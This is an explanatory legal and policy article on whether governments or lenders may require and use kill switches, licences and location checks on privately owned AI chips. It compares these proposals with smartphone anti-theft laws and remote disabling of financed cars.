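# Legal authority to mandate shutdown or safeguards on privately owned AI compute

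## What is being mandated, and on whom

Some laws require the makers of privately owned goods, such as phones and vehicles, to build in controls that buyers did not ask for. The control may be a kill switch, which lets someone disable the device remotely, or a safeguard, which limits what the device will do without turning it off. In the 2020s, policy researchers and then legislators in the United States began to discuss similar controls for the chips that train and run artificial intelligence, including chips owned by private companies and individuals. Whether a government could lawfully impose these controls depends a good deal on what it requires and who has to supply it.

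### Chips, weights and where a model runs

AI compute means the chips and servers used to train and run AI models, chiefly graphics processors (GPUs) and similar accelerators. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) defines compute as the processing power needed for that work. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single piece of arithmetic. The high-end chips that fill AI data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, according to an estimate cited in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). But gaming GPUs can be used too. The same paper notes that some customers have bought them in bulk and wired them together to train AI, in breach of the terms of service of NVIDIA, the dominant designer of AI chips.

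A model consists mostly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that software applies to a user's input. Training is the long computation that sets those numbers, and for the most advanced models it uses many thousands of chips. Running a model means applying the finished weights to new input, which takes far less hardware, sometimes a single machine. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so that anyone with enough hardware can download and use them.

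A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and the provider can cut off a user by suspending their account. There is no such account when a model runs locally, on hardware that its user owns or controls. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates access control by cloud providers as deployable today, but adds that it does not cover compute on the owner's own premises at all. This is why there is interest in the chip itself and in its firmware, the low-level software that is stored on a device and controls its hardware.

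### Functions a law could require on a chip

Location verification is the mildest of the proposed functions. O'Gara and colleagues describe the usual design, in which the chip opens an encrypted connection to a "landmark" server at a known location. The server sends a challenge, the chip signs its reply with a private key that no other chip has, and the server checks the signature and records the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. A reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds cannot have come from more than about 1,500 kilometres away. Measurements from several landmarks narrow the chip's location to a region. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the precision as relatively low, which is unsurprising given how much internet routes vary.

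An owner who wants to cheat gains little by slowing the chip's replies, because that only widens the area where the chip might be. Speeding them up over a private fibre line helps more if the server has assumed ordinary internet delays. Copying the private key into a second chip in a permitted area defeats the check altogether, so the scheme depends on keeping the key from the chip's owner. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version that reveals little about the owner, because the chip takes the measurement itself and reports only that it is in a permitted area.

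Location verification can stop a chip from running only if the chip's operation depends on the result. For example, *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that governments require new AI chips to attest securely to their location (send signed evidence of it) to function.

An offline licence is a permission, stored on the chip, to run for a set time or perform a set amount of computation. O'Gara and colleagues divide it into a licence signed by the issuer, a meter and a throttling action. The meter counts down in hours, energy, arithmetic operations or ticks of the chip's internal clock. When it reaches zero, the chip slows or stops until its operator loads a new licence. Because all the checking happens on the chip, a machine with no internet connection can comply, and the operator can bring the renewal on physical media.

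Throttling a chip when its licence expires is gentler than shutting it off, but how much gentler depends on how far performance is cut. Ansari summarises an offline-licensing design from RAND, a US research organisation, in which a GPU with an expired licence falls back to 1% of its computational performance. A job that used to take a day would take more than three months, so for most purposes the GPU would be unusable. The closest commercial equivalent is Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licences to unlock particular functions of a server processor. It shows that the technique works, but Intel's customers pay to add functions to a chip that already runs, which is very different from needing a licence to keep the chip running.

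Remote disablement can take the form of a stop command, but in the chip proposals it usually relies on the same licence: the issuer withholds the renewal, and the chip stops working when the licence expires. The most detailed circuit design, by the researcher James Petrie, scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of logic that the chip needs to function. According to Ansari, 10,000 of these blocks would take up less than 1% of the area of an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU. The choice between a command and a lapsed licence changes the owner's legal position. To send a stop command, an official has to decide to act against a particular machine, whereas an official who issues renewals can stop the same machine by doing nothing, which leaves the owner to request a renewal.

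Tamper response protects the other functions from the owner. When a sealed enclosure detects an intrusion, the chip erases its secret keys or blows microscopic fuses that disable it. This is the harshest item on the list, because a clumsy repair could presumably trigger it and no later decision would restore the chip.

### What exists and what would need new hardware

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires research and development (R&D), and speculative. The ratings for the functions above are as follows.

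| Function | What designers could build on | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification in software | Secure processing area on the H100 | Near-term |
| Location verification in tamper-resistant hardware | The software version, plus stronger protection for the key | Requires R&D |
| Offline licence enforced in hardware | Counters already on the H100; Intel On Demand | Requires R&D |
| Off-switch embedded in the chip | Published circuit designs | Requires R&D |
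| Remote disablement | Signed firmware and remote attestation | Requires R&D; speculative politically |
| Tamper response in a sealed enclosure | Open-source security processors | Requires R&D |

The function closest to being used only monitors chips, and every function that would slow or stop a chip is still being researched. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to fully develop such mechanisms, which would then take another 4 years to spread widely enough to matter.

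Researchers disagree about whether safeguards can be added to chips that people already own. Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom works for the campaign group PauseAI, say offline licensing would be easy because chipmakers could add it to existing chips through a firmware update within a year. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) likewise proposes a firmware update for location checks. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) says the mechanisms do not exist on current hardware and that nobody can retrofit them unless the chip already carries certain firmware. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Al Ramiah and colleagues themselves rate the firmware version's resistance to tampering as low. An update also works only if the owner cannot restore the previous version, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*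 judges the H100's protection against this probably too weak. A firmware licence on existing chips would therefore probably work only on owners who cooperate, and the law would need new hardware or an inspector to deal with those who don't.

NVIDIA publicly opposes building kill switches into GPUs. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that NVIDIA GPUs have no kill switches or backdoors, and argues that building one in would give attackers a single point of failure. The company does supply Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software for data-centre operators. According to NVIDIA, the software runs a small program on each server that reads the state of the GPUs but cannot change the server's configuration. Its integrity check, which confirms that a GPU is genuine and its firmware unaltered, works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so it does not cover the older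 H100, the chip that many of the proposals take as their starting point.

### Four questions to ask of any such law

The duty to build the function could fall on chip designers, of which there are very few, making the duty easy to police, or on everyone who owns a suitable machine. It could also fall on the sellers, importers and cloud providers in between. A law can bind several of these groups at once, for instance by requiring the designer to build a control and forbidding everyone else to remove it.

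Mandates differ in when the duty attaches. A point-of-sale mandate applies when someone makes or sells a new device, and exempts devices people already own. Some duties attach at export, as would those in the Chip Security Act, a US bill to require location verification on advanced chips sent abroad. A retroactive mandate reaches devices that people already own. Exempting existing devices delays the mandate's full effect. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that data-centre chips already in circulation would stay in operation for a substantial period even if every new generation carried the controls. If existing devices are included, somebody has to install the function on property the owner bought without it.

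The trigger holder is the person or body entitled to use the switch, which might be the owner, the maker, a lender, an operator or a government. In its statement against kill switches, NVIDIA contrasts a phone owner's optional ability to wipe a lost phone, which the owner controls, with a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the argument, but the distinction is valid because identical circuitry can serve either arrangement. For AI chips, some designers would split the power by requiring all or most of a defined group of governments to approve an operating licence.

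The technical literature offers less on what notice, review and override bind that holder. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that when slow replies leave a chip's location in doubt, the regulator could assume the chip has been smuggled. They also list the rate of false alarms among the unsolved problems. Under such a rule, a congested network connection could be mistaken for smuggling. The owner's protection would then depend heavily on whether they get a warning, can show the machine to an inspector, and can keep it running during the dispute. The choice of function limits what these procedures can achieve. A licence with an expiry date gives the owner some notice, and the issuer can reverse a refusal by granting a new licence, but a blown fuse cannot be reversed.

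### Statute, contract and order

The authority for a control can come from a statute that requires it, a contract that permits it, or an order to use a control that already exists. These are easy to confuse because all three can result in the same machine being shut down.

A statute can require a manufacturer to include a function whether or not customers want it, as the Chip Security Act would for location verification. A contract requires the customer's agreement, though a customer who needs the chips may agree reluctantly. NVIDIA first presented its Fleet Intelligence software as an opt-in service that customers would install themselves. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for US export-control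 audits. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report of a similar arrangement, in which cloud providers must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. In both cases the requirement is a supplier's condition of doing business, even if its purpose is to satisfy a government. A contract can also forbid a use without any function to enforce the ban, as NVIDIA's terms for gaming GPUs did.

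A court or agency order directs someone to act in a particular case. Orders depend more than the other forms of authority on what those forms have already put in place, as the life of a hypothetical GPU shows.

Suppose a statute requires every new AI chip to carry a 90-day offline licence, and names a licence issuer. The maker must build in the licensing function before it can sell the chip. A dealer puts the chip in a server, and its only duty is to leave the function alone. A finance company buys the server and leases it to an animation studio, which will own it after the last payment. The lease adds a term that is not in the statute, allowing the finance company to ask the issuer to withhold the next renewal if the studio misses two payments. The studio has agreed to this term and can insist on whatever warning the lease promises.

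When the studio pays in full, it owns the machine and the finance company's right ends, but the chip still has the licence function, and the licence still expires every 90 days. A year later, an agency decides that the studio is running a dangerous model and orders the issuer to refuse renewal. The studio never consented to that, and the lease gives the agency no authority to order it. A statute that requires makers to build a function does not necessarily allow officials to use it for this purpose, so the agency needs a legal power of its own. If the studio had bought an older chip without the function, the issuer would have had nothing to withhold. The agency would then have had to act against the machine itself, or find a law that let it compel someone to write and install new firmware.

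## Anti-theft kill switches in phones

California has required a kill switch in new smartphones since July 2015, and the same statute restricts officials' use of it. The requirement was meant to deter street robbery by making stolen phones unusable to anyone but their owners. According to the findings in Senate Bill No. 962 (2014), smartphone thefts accounted for 30 to 40 percent of robberies in many large American cities, and some of those robberies ended in death. George Gascón, then San Francisco's district attorney, sponsored the bill, and SFist (2017) credits the text to Mark Leno, then a state senator.

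### What California requires

The bill became section 22761 of California's Business and Professions Code. It applies to smartphones made on or after July 1, 2015 that a retailer sells in California or ships to a customer there. It does not cover tablets, laptops, basic phones or secondhand sales.

The manufacturer or operating system provider must supply a "technological solution" with each phone. Once someone triggers it and the phone receives the signal, the solution must be able to stop an unauthorised user from making calls, sending texts, browsing the web or running apps. It does not have to block emergency calls or public alerts. A thief can presumably delay the lock by keeping the phone offline, but a phone that can never go online is not worth much.

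The lock must also survive a hard reset, which returns a phone to its factory state, and a downgrade to an older operating system, so that only an authorised user can reactivate the phone on a wireless network. This requirement is meant to prevent the resale of stolen phones. Owners could already erase a stolen phone remotely, as Consumer Reports' *Smartphone thefts drop as kill switch usage grows* (2015) points out, but a thief could still sell an erased phone if it could be set up again.

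The lock must be reversible, so that an owner who recovers the phone can use it again. Only an authorised user, or someone that user has chosen, may turn the lock off or decline to turn it on, and they may do so at any time. During setup, the phone must prompt the user to enable the lock. The section requires only this prompt, although Kopytoff (2014) reported in Fortune, when the governor signed the bill on August 25, 2014, that new phones would have to come with the features switched on.

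Leaving the choice to owners had a drawback. The legislature itself found that anti-theft technology has to be ubiquitous to work, because thieves cannot tell which phones have it enabled. On that reasoning, each owner who declines the lock makes everyone's phone slightly more attractive to steal. Many owners go without protection when they have to set it up themselves. In the Consumer Reports survey, only 46% of respondents locked their screens with a four-digit PIN or anything stronger.

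The section exempts a model that first appeared before January 1, 2015 if nobody could reasonably re-engineer it to support the lock, for instance because it cannot take the necessary update. The section never applied to phones that people already owned in mid-2015, because their makers had built them before the start date.

Anyone who knowingly sells a non-compliant phone at retail in California may have to pay between $500 and $2,500 per phone. Only the state attorney general, a district attorney or a city attorney can sue, so a robbery victim whose phone lacked the lock has no claim under the section. If hackers defeat the lock, the seller is liable only if the manufacturer or operating system provider had already warned that the weakness could not be fixed. The section sets no separate penalty for manufacturers, but those that run their own shops are also sellers, and the rest need retailers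 willing to stock their phones.

### Minnesota's law and the federal bill

Minnesota legislated first, in May 2014, but required much less. Under section 325F.698 of the Minnesota Statutes (2025), a new smartphone made from July 1, 2015 must have preloaded anti-theft functionality "or be capable of downloading that functionality", at no cost to the buyer. The function does not have to disable the phone, survive a reset or block reactivation, so almost any phone that can run a free tracking app would seem to comply. MPR News' *Will the "kill switch" cellphone law help Minnesotans?* (2014) reported that Sean Hollister, a journalist at The Verge, considered the law toothless. The act may do more through its other half, which regulates sales of used phones, according to *Reducing cell phone theft* (Eleff, 2014), a summary for the state's House of Representatives.

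In Congress, a 2014 bill known as H.R. 4065 would have created a national mandate, but it never became law.

The phone industry's trade group, CTIA, at first opposed kill switches but announced a voluntary commitment to offer them in April 2014, according to The Register's *Cellphone kill switches kill cellphone snatchers*. The commitment covered new phones sold in the United States from July 2015, the month both state mandates took effect. Google and Microsoft promised kill switches in their next operating systems only after Minnesota had passed its law. Companies that expect a mandate may comply early to avoid a stricter one, so it is hard to say how much of the change the statutes caused.

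### When officials may use the switch

Subdivision (e) of the California section applies section 7908 of the Public Utilities Code to any government agency's request to interrupt communications service using the lock. Section 7908 restricted the power of state and local bodies to cut off phone service.

Section 7908 required a court order before an interruption of service. The judge had to find probable cause that someone was using the service, or would use it, for an unlawful purpose. The judge also had to find that serious, direct and immediate danger to public safety, health or welfare would follow without immediate action, and that the interruption was narrow enough not to infringe protected speech or other rights. The order had to identify the service it covered and require the interruption to end once the danger passed.

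An agency could act before getting a court order only in an extreme emergency, when there was immediate danger of death or great bodily injury and no time to reach a judge. It then had to apply for an order within six hours, or within 24 hours if that was impossible, in which case it had to explain the delay under penalty of perjury. It also had to give the service provider a signed statement describing the emergency.

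California's Assembly Bill No. 1034 (2017) repealed section 7908 and put a revised version into the Penal Code, where section 11471 has contained the basic prohibition since January 1, 2018. The revised version keeps the six-hour and 24-hour limits. Under section 11473, a judge must now also find that the interruption would leave ample other means of communication. The agency must generally notify the affected customer, if it knows who that is, and the customer can petition the superior court to restore the service. However, the judge can issue the order without hearing the customer first, and can end a service permanently on probable cause that it is part of a continuing criminal enterprise. In a hostage or barricade situation, a senior police officer can have the suspect's service cut off without a court order.

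In an online copy of the phone statute, LegalFina's *Section § 22760*, subdivision (e) still refers to the repealed section 7908. This probably does not free officials to use the lock. Under section 9604 of the Government Code, when the legislature carries provisions into another statute, a reference to the old version counts as a reference to the new one, as long as the new one restates and continues the old. The 2017 act kept most of the old test but also changed it, so one could argue that it does not meet this condition. The Penal Code's ban on interrupting phone service might cover the lock anyway, though an agency could reply that disabling one handset leaves the customer's service intact.

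Even if the cross-reference holds, the protection has gaps. It binds state and local government but not federal agencies. It does not apply when the customer consents, when a service contract allows the interruption, or when the interruption results from executing a search warrant. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation were most concerned about the warrant exception when a state commission was drafting the changes, according to Government Technology's *Advocacy Groups Ask State Commission to Modify Law for Restricting Communication Services*. Warrants have constitutional limits, but a judge who issues one does not have to make the Penal Code's findings about danger and alternative means of communication. The exception does not itself authorise anyone to shut off a phone, so officials who rely on a warrant need another source for that power.

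### Phone thefts before and after the lock

Apple introduced its kill switch, Activation Lock, in September 2013, almost two years before the mandates took effect. Most of the evidence therefore concerns a feature that Apple added under pressure from prosecutors, when no statute required it.

In June 2014 the Secure Our Smartphones initiative, a coalition of officials that Gascón co-chaired, published a comparison of thefts by phone brand. In New York City, iPhone thefts fell by 17% in the first five months of 2014 while Samsung thefts rose by 51%. In San Francisco, iPhone thefts fell by 38% and Samsung thefts rose by 12%. Samsung had a lock on a few models at most, introduced in 2013 according to Consumer Reports or in April 2014 according to The Register. The comparison is useful because most rival explanations would affect both brands. For example, the United States began blacklisting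 stolen handsets in 2013, according to *Preventing phone theft and robbery* (Farrell, 2015), but a blacklist stops stolen phones of every make from connecting to phone networks.

The percentages do not show how much theft the lock prevented. Elmer-DeWitt (2014), in *No, phone thieves don't prefer Samsung to Apple*, complained that the officials had left out the underlying counts. If thieves took far more iPhones than Samsungs to begin with, a 38% fall in iPhone robberies may mean hundreds fewer, and a 12% rise in Samsung robberies only a handful more. If the two counts started out about equal, part of the iPhone decline may have come from thieves switching to Samsungs.

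Gascón's office later released counts, reported by the local news site SFBay, that partly settle this for San Francisco. The figures below for other phones are the total minus iPhones.

| Robberies in San Francisco | 2013 | 2014 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhones | 1,559 | 936 | −40% |
| Other smartphones | 809 | 792 | −2% |
| All smartphones | 2,368 | 1,728 | −27% |

iPhones account for 623 of the 640 fewer robberies. Robbers do not seem to have moved on to other phones in any great number, and a general decline in robbery would not have spared the other brands. This is probably the best evidence that the lock worked, although it comes from one city and from the office of the law's chief advocate.

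Results elsewhere were mixed. iPhone thefts fell by 25% in New York in the twelve months after Apple added the lock, according to Fortune's *Those 'kill switches' on smartphones are working* (2015). But Wall Street Journal figures in 9to5Mac's *Theft-deterrence of Activation Lock lower than expected in some cities* show that thefts fell by only 11% in Oakland and 17% in Austin, and rose by 32% in Seattle. Gascón suggested that thieves kept stealing iPhones because older ones were not locked by default and locked ones might still sell for parts. That is plausible, but older iPhones in San Francisco were not locked by default either.

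A British government analysis of Metropolitan Police data found that the theft rate for Apple phones in London fell from roughly double Samsung's to about one and a half times Samsung's in the 100 days after Apple released iOS 7, which included Activation Lock (Civil Service Quarterly, 2014). This is weaker evidence than the San Francisco counts because the ratio would also fall if thieves stole more Samsung phones. iOS 7 also changed the passcode from opt-in to opt-out, which could itself have deterred thieves.

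The national figures show a large fall in thefts but are less reliable. Consumer Reports (2014) estimated that thieves took 3.1 million Americans' smartphones in 2013, nearly double the 1.6 million of the year before. Its estimate for 2014 was 2.1 million. The organisation warned that the two latest surveys used slightly different methods, which could explain some of the drop. The earlier one questioned 3,110 adults with home internet connections, according to Fox News. The categories may also have changed between surveys. The figure for lost phones rose from at least 1.4 million in 2013 to 3.1 million in 2014, but the 2013 figure counted only phones that owners never recovered. If some phones that would have counted as stolen in 2013 counted as lost in 2014, part of the fall in theft came from the change in categories.

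There is less evidence for the period after the mandate. San Francisco police recorded 22% fewer smartphone robberies in 2016 than in 2015, and 50% fewer than in 2013. The Register reported that larceny in the city fell 8% and property crime 9% between 2015 and 2016, so phone robbery fell faster than either. Gascón credited the statute. But if both sets of figures count the same offences, more than half of the decline since 2013 had happened by the end of 2014, before any phone had to comply.

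The statute itself probably contributed by bringing in the companies that lagged behind Apple. After the industry's voluntary commitment, many people expected Google to build a kill switch into Android 5.0 in late 2014, but phone makers did not implement it. Apple switched its lock on by default in the iPhone 6 that autumn, which is more than California requires. These figures do not separate the effect of the mandate from the spread of a feature that customers wanted anyway.

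Farrell, a criminologist, doubted that the benefits would last. Blacklisting had also seemed sound in theory, but thieves learned to reprogram a phone's identity number, and one study estimated that 5 to 8 percent of phones in use in Britain had been reprogrammed. Farrell argued that a kill switch that owners can reverse may be open to the same kind of attack. The worry was reasonable, but it predates the mandates, and San Francisco's robberies kept falling for at least another year. Letting owners reverse a shutdown protects them, but it also gives thieves a method they can try to copy.

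### Who builds the lock and who controls it

California requires manufacturers and operating system providers to supply the lock, and enforces the requirement against retailers. The mandate applies at the point of sale, so it could take full effect only as people replaced their old phones.

Only the "authorized user", which the section does not define, can trigger the lock. This is usually the owner, but when an employee carries a phone that an employer owns, it is unclear from the text which of them is the authorized user. The section neither requires makers to offer further locking services nor forbids them from doing so. The owner can refuse or reverse the mandatory lock, and can ask a court to restore their phone service if the state interrupts it.

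These terms suit theft, where the owner and the government want the same thing. They would do little to stop an owner from running a dangerous AI model, because that owner would control the switch and could opt out of it. A legislature that wanted a switch for officials would have to drop the opt-out. California's limits on official use would not automatically apply to GPUs, because they protect communication services that connect to the public telephone network and must provide access to 911. GPU owners would need a protection written for computers.

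## Lenders' power to disable financed cars

When someone buys a car on credit, the lender may control a kill switch in it, whereas the owner of a California phone controls the phone's lock. No statute requires lenders to install kill switches, but they ask for them as a condition of subprime loans, which go to people with poor credit records. Elvy (2024), in *The Vehicle Monitoring and Collection Technology Era*, cites a 2016 estimate that up to 70 percent of subprime borrowers' cars have tracking or disabling technology. The estimate may be too high, because it comes from a vice president of a company that sells the devices.

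A starter interrupt device, installed in the dashboard, can stop a car's ignition from working. *Preventing a Boom from Turning Bust* (Atta-Krah 2016) describes a version in which the lender gives the borrower a code after each payment. The borrower enters the code on a small remote control, and the car will then start until the next due date. The offline licence that researchers have proposed for AI chips works in essentially the same way, except that it requires an official's approval instead of a loan payment. Newer devices also take direct commands from the lender, and many report the car's location.

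### Possession, equipment and the family car

The lender's authority comes from the loan contract and from Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on commercial transactions. A borrower who buys a car on credit usually grants the lender a security interest, which is a claim on the car if the borrower defaults. Section 9-609, which every state has enacted in some version, sets out what the lender may do after a default.

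*Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 9-609* allows the lender to take possession of the collateral, meaning the property that secures the loan, or to "render equipment unusable" without removing it and sell it on the debtor's premises. The lender can do either without going to court, as long as it does not breach the peace.

The section does not define a breach of the peace. According to Elvy, some courts look mainly at whether the creditor entered the debtor's premises and whether the debtor objected. That test suits repossession in person, but it may not much restrain a lender that disables a car remotely, because the lender does not enter the premises and usually meets nobody who could object.

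The separate disabling power covers only equipment. According to the official comment, printed in the Maine Legislature's *An Act to Adopt the Model Revised Article 9 Secured Transactions*, moving heavy equipment out of a plant and storing it may be impractical or too expensive, but the section does not validate unreasonable action by the lender. Article 9 sorts goods into four classes that do not overlap: consumer goods, equipment, farm products and inventory, according to CALI's *Official Comments to New Article 9*. The class depends on use, so a plumber's van is equipment, but the same van is consumer goods if a family buys it mainly for household use.

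A lender that wants to disable a family car therefore has to argue that disabling counts as taking possession, or that the contract alone is enough. Courts have not settled the point. In *Dawson*, a 2006 case, an Ohio bankruptcy court held that a device had interfered with the borrower's use of her car but had not deprived her of possession. But a Georgia appeals court accepted in 1990 that a creditor could repossess a car through "constructive possession", without physical control of it.

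Borrowers could gain or lose whether or not disabling a car counts as taking possession of it. If it does not, the bar on breaching the peace may not apply to a family car at all, an argument Elvy considers strong. If it does, the lender takes on further duties, including selling the car in a commercially reasonable way. In the Illinois case *Overland Bond v. Calhoun*, a borrower alleged that the lender had left a kill switch on for more than two years without collecting or selling the car, which lost value in the meantime. A lender that delays like this without good reason may be unable to collect the rest of the debt.

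### Nevada's conditions

A 2017 Nevada law treats disabling a car's starter as a constructive repossession (section 598.9715 of the Nevada Revised Statutes, as published by FindLaw). Two earlier bills had failed. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts, T. Candice Smith of Las Vegas testified during debate over the first bill, in 2013, that her steering wheel had locked and her car had shut off on Interstate 15. Device makers say that a properly installed unit cannot stop a moving car.

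The statute requires a written agreement about the device, separate from the loan contract, before the borrower signs that contract. The lender may not disable the car until at least 30 days after the due date of a missed payment. It must also give the borrower actual notice at least 48 hours beforehand, which can be a clear visual signal to the driver. The borrower must have the name, address and toll-free number of someone with authority to turn the car back on.

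Once the lender has disabled the car, the borrower can still start it in an emergency at least twice in each payment cycle and drive it for at least 24 hours each time. Someone who pays weekly therefore gets far more emergency driving than someone who pays monthly. The lender may use the device to prevent the car from starting, but not to turn off a running engine or to sound a warning for more than 20 continuous seconds.

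Lenders cannot charge for installing or using the device, unless a borrower chooses to keep a tracker after paying off the car. A lender that breaks the agreement commits a deceptive trade practice, and borrowers cannot waive any of these protections. But the section exempts vehicles intended for business use and lenders that are the car's manufacturer or its affiliate. A company that buys a delivery van on credit gets none of these protections, even though the uniform code gives its lender the clearer right to disable the van.

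### Rules in other states

| State | Who must comply | Wait and warning before disabling | Protection in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | Lenders and long-term lessors, with the exemptions above | 30 days after a missed due date; 48 hours' notice | Two 24-hour uses per payment cycle |
| California | Dealers that finance the cars they sell | Warning 5 days ahead on weekly contracts, 10 on others; final warning at least 48 hours ahead | At least 24 hours' use after the first disabling |
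| New Jersey | Lenders on consumer vehicles | 5 days in default on weekly contracts, 10 on others; 72 hours' warning | At least 48 hours' use |
| Connecticut | Secured lenders and lessors generally | 15 days' notice | No disabling if the lender has reason to know it will seriously harm the public |
| Colorado | Secured lenders generally | None | No disabling if immediate injury is reasonably foreseeable |

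California's law covers only "buy-here-pay-here" dealers. According to FindLaw, they must let the buyer choose how to receive warnings, such as by phone call or text message. The law's emergency provision, which CounselStack quotes, is weaker than Nevada's because it guarantees only one period of use.

Elvy reads Colorado's rule as limited to equipment and therefore unlikely to help someone with a family car. But another Colorado provision, Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 4-9-629*, applies the same injury test to motor vehicles regardless of the contract's terms. It refers to a lender "taking possession" of the vehicle, so it is again unclear whether remote disabling counts.

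Most states have no law specific to these devices. In 2018, Pew counted half a dozen states that did, and Elvy's 2024 survey covers about the same number, including New York. Elsewhere, lenders rely on their contracts and on general repossession law. A spokeswoman for North Carolina's Department of Justice told Pew that the state's repossession law lets a lender disable a car after missed payments. If that is right, the code's distinction between equipment and consumer goods makes little practical difference there.

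### Wrongful shutdowns by USASF

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that enforces consumer finance law, sued the loan servicer USASF on August 2, 2023. According to the CFPB, USASF collected payments on loans from an affiliated dealer with 31 dealerships in the Southeast. Under USASF's policy, devices in the cars sounded warnings for the first four days after a missed payment and disabled the car on the fifth, unless the borrower had promised to pay.

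The CFPB's *Complaint* (2023) alleged that USASF had wrongly disabled cars at least 7,500 times and wrongly sounded warnings more than 71,000 times. In at least 5,200 of the cases where USASF disabled a car, the borrower was not in default or had promised to pay, and in at least 1,500 others USASF had explicitly promised not to disable it. USASF admitted the totals to the Bureau and blamed programming errors, miscommunication between systems and human error.

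Federal law treats a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The Bureau applied this test to USASF's mistakes. It did not argue that disabling a car after five days was unfair in itself, so the case offers little guidance on lenders that follow their own rules.

USASF filed for bankruptcy three weeks after the suit and never answered the complaint. In its *Opinion and Order* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia found USASF liable by default, meaning it treated the Bureau's factual allegations as admitted. The judge considered that the instability caused by unlawful fees and collection would far outweigh any small benefit from cheaper loans. But she required better evidence before accepting the Bureau's estimates of harm, which included $500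 for each wrongful disabling and $100 for each day of wrongful warnings.

In its *Judgment* (2024), dated November 26, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia awarded about $25.5 million in compensation, $7.1 million in restitution and a $10 million penalty. The CFPB's *USASF Servicing, LLC* lists five unfair practices, and misuse of the devices is only one of them. The Bureau had sought compensation for wrongful repossessions, disablings and warnings, and restitution for unearned premiums on a product that covers part of the loan if the car is wrecked. At $500 each, the 7,500 disablings would account for only about $3.75 million. The total award matches the claim the Bureau filed in the bankruptcy that February, so the court seems to have accepted the estimates in the end. That claim was unsecured, so what borrowers receive depends on what the bankrupt company has left.

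The Bureau has since cut back its enforcement sharply. *CFPB Enforcement Actions Dismissed or Terminated Under Trump's CFPB* (2026), a memo by Protect Borrowers, Consumer Federation of America and Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund, counts 23 pending cases dismissed, at least 23 settled orders ended or modified, and one new case begun. These groups oppose the cuts, but their memo lists the cases individually. In April 2025 the Bureau withdrew from a suit against Credit Acceptance, a large subprime auto lender, and New York's attorney general is continuing the case alone. The federal ban on unfair practices still applies, but for now a lender that repeated USASF's errors would probably face a greater risk of being sued by a state attorney general or a borrower than by the Bureau.

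### The industry's defence of the devices

Lenders and device makers argue that the switch helps borrowers avoid repossession and lets lenders serve people they would otherwise turn away. Auto Remarketing's *New Nevada law greatly impacts GPS & starter interrupt usage* reports their testimony against the Nevada bill. A trade association representative said that lower risk often means lower interest rates, and that a borrower who pays after a shutdown can drive again sooner than one whose car has been towed. The finance director of one lender said the company had written 3,200 contracts in the five years after it adopted the devices in 2011, an increase of more than 1,000 percent. The devices probably don't account for all of that growth, because subprime car lending was booming nationally in the same period.

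Comparing a shutdown to repossession is fair only if the lender would otherwise have repossessed the car. USASF's policy was to disable a car when the borrower was five days late but to repossess it only after 60 days, so a borrower who was a week late would otherwise still have had a working car.

Device makers have a better argument against Nevada's 30-day wait. Corinne Kirkendall of the device maker PassTime said that someone who pays weekly could be four or five payments behind by then, and that borrowers who miss two payments typically cannot catch up. An earlier shutdown might get them to pay while the debt is still manageable, but it can also make payment harder. Sophia Romero, a legal aid lawyer in Nevada, told Pew that many clients' due dates did not match their paydays, so their cars were "off most of the time" and they could not get to work.

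The devices probably widen access to credit, but some of the extra loans may be bad. Atta-Krah argues that lenders use the switch instead of checking whether a borrower can afford the loan, and that this leads to more defaults.

### GPUs bought on credit

A company that borrows to buy GPUs can pledge them as collateral. If it uses them in its own business, they very likely count as equipment, and section 9-609 would let the lender disable them in place after a default. The lender would not need an AI statute or, in most states, a clause on remote disabling in the loan agreement. The drafters' reason for the power applies well to GPUs, since racks of servers are expensive to move and store.

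It is less clear whether the disabling power covers GPUs that cloud companies rent out. Article 9 classes goods that a business leases to others, or holds for lease, as inventory, and the disabling power does not mention inventory. Goods supplied under a service contract can also be inventory, so the GPUs might be inventory even if the cloud company is selling a computing service rather than leasing hardware. The lender could still repossess the machines or rely on a disabling clause in its contract. A gaming GPU bought on credit for home use counts as consumer goods, so its owner is in much the same position as the owner of a family car.

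A lender's right to disable a GPU is of limited use without a way to do it, and Section 9-609 does not oblige a chip designer to build a switch or a licence issuer to take a lender's instructions. Today a lender might cut the power or use whatever control over the servers the borrower has agreed to give it, but entering a data centre over the operator's objection could breach the peace. If chips carried offline licences and the issuer agreed to cooperate, the lender could disable them without entering the building. A licensing mandate meant for AI safety could therefore also make lenders more powerful.

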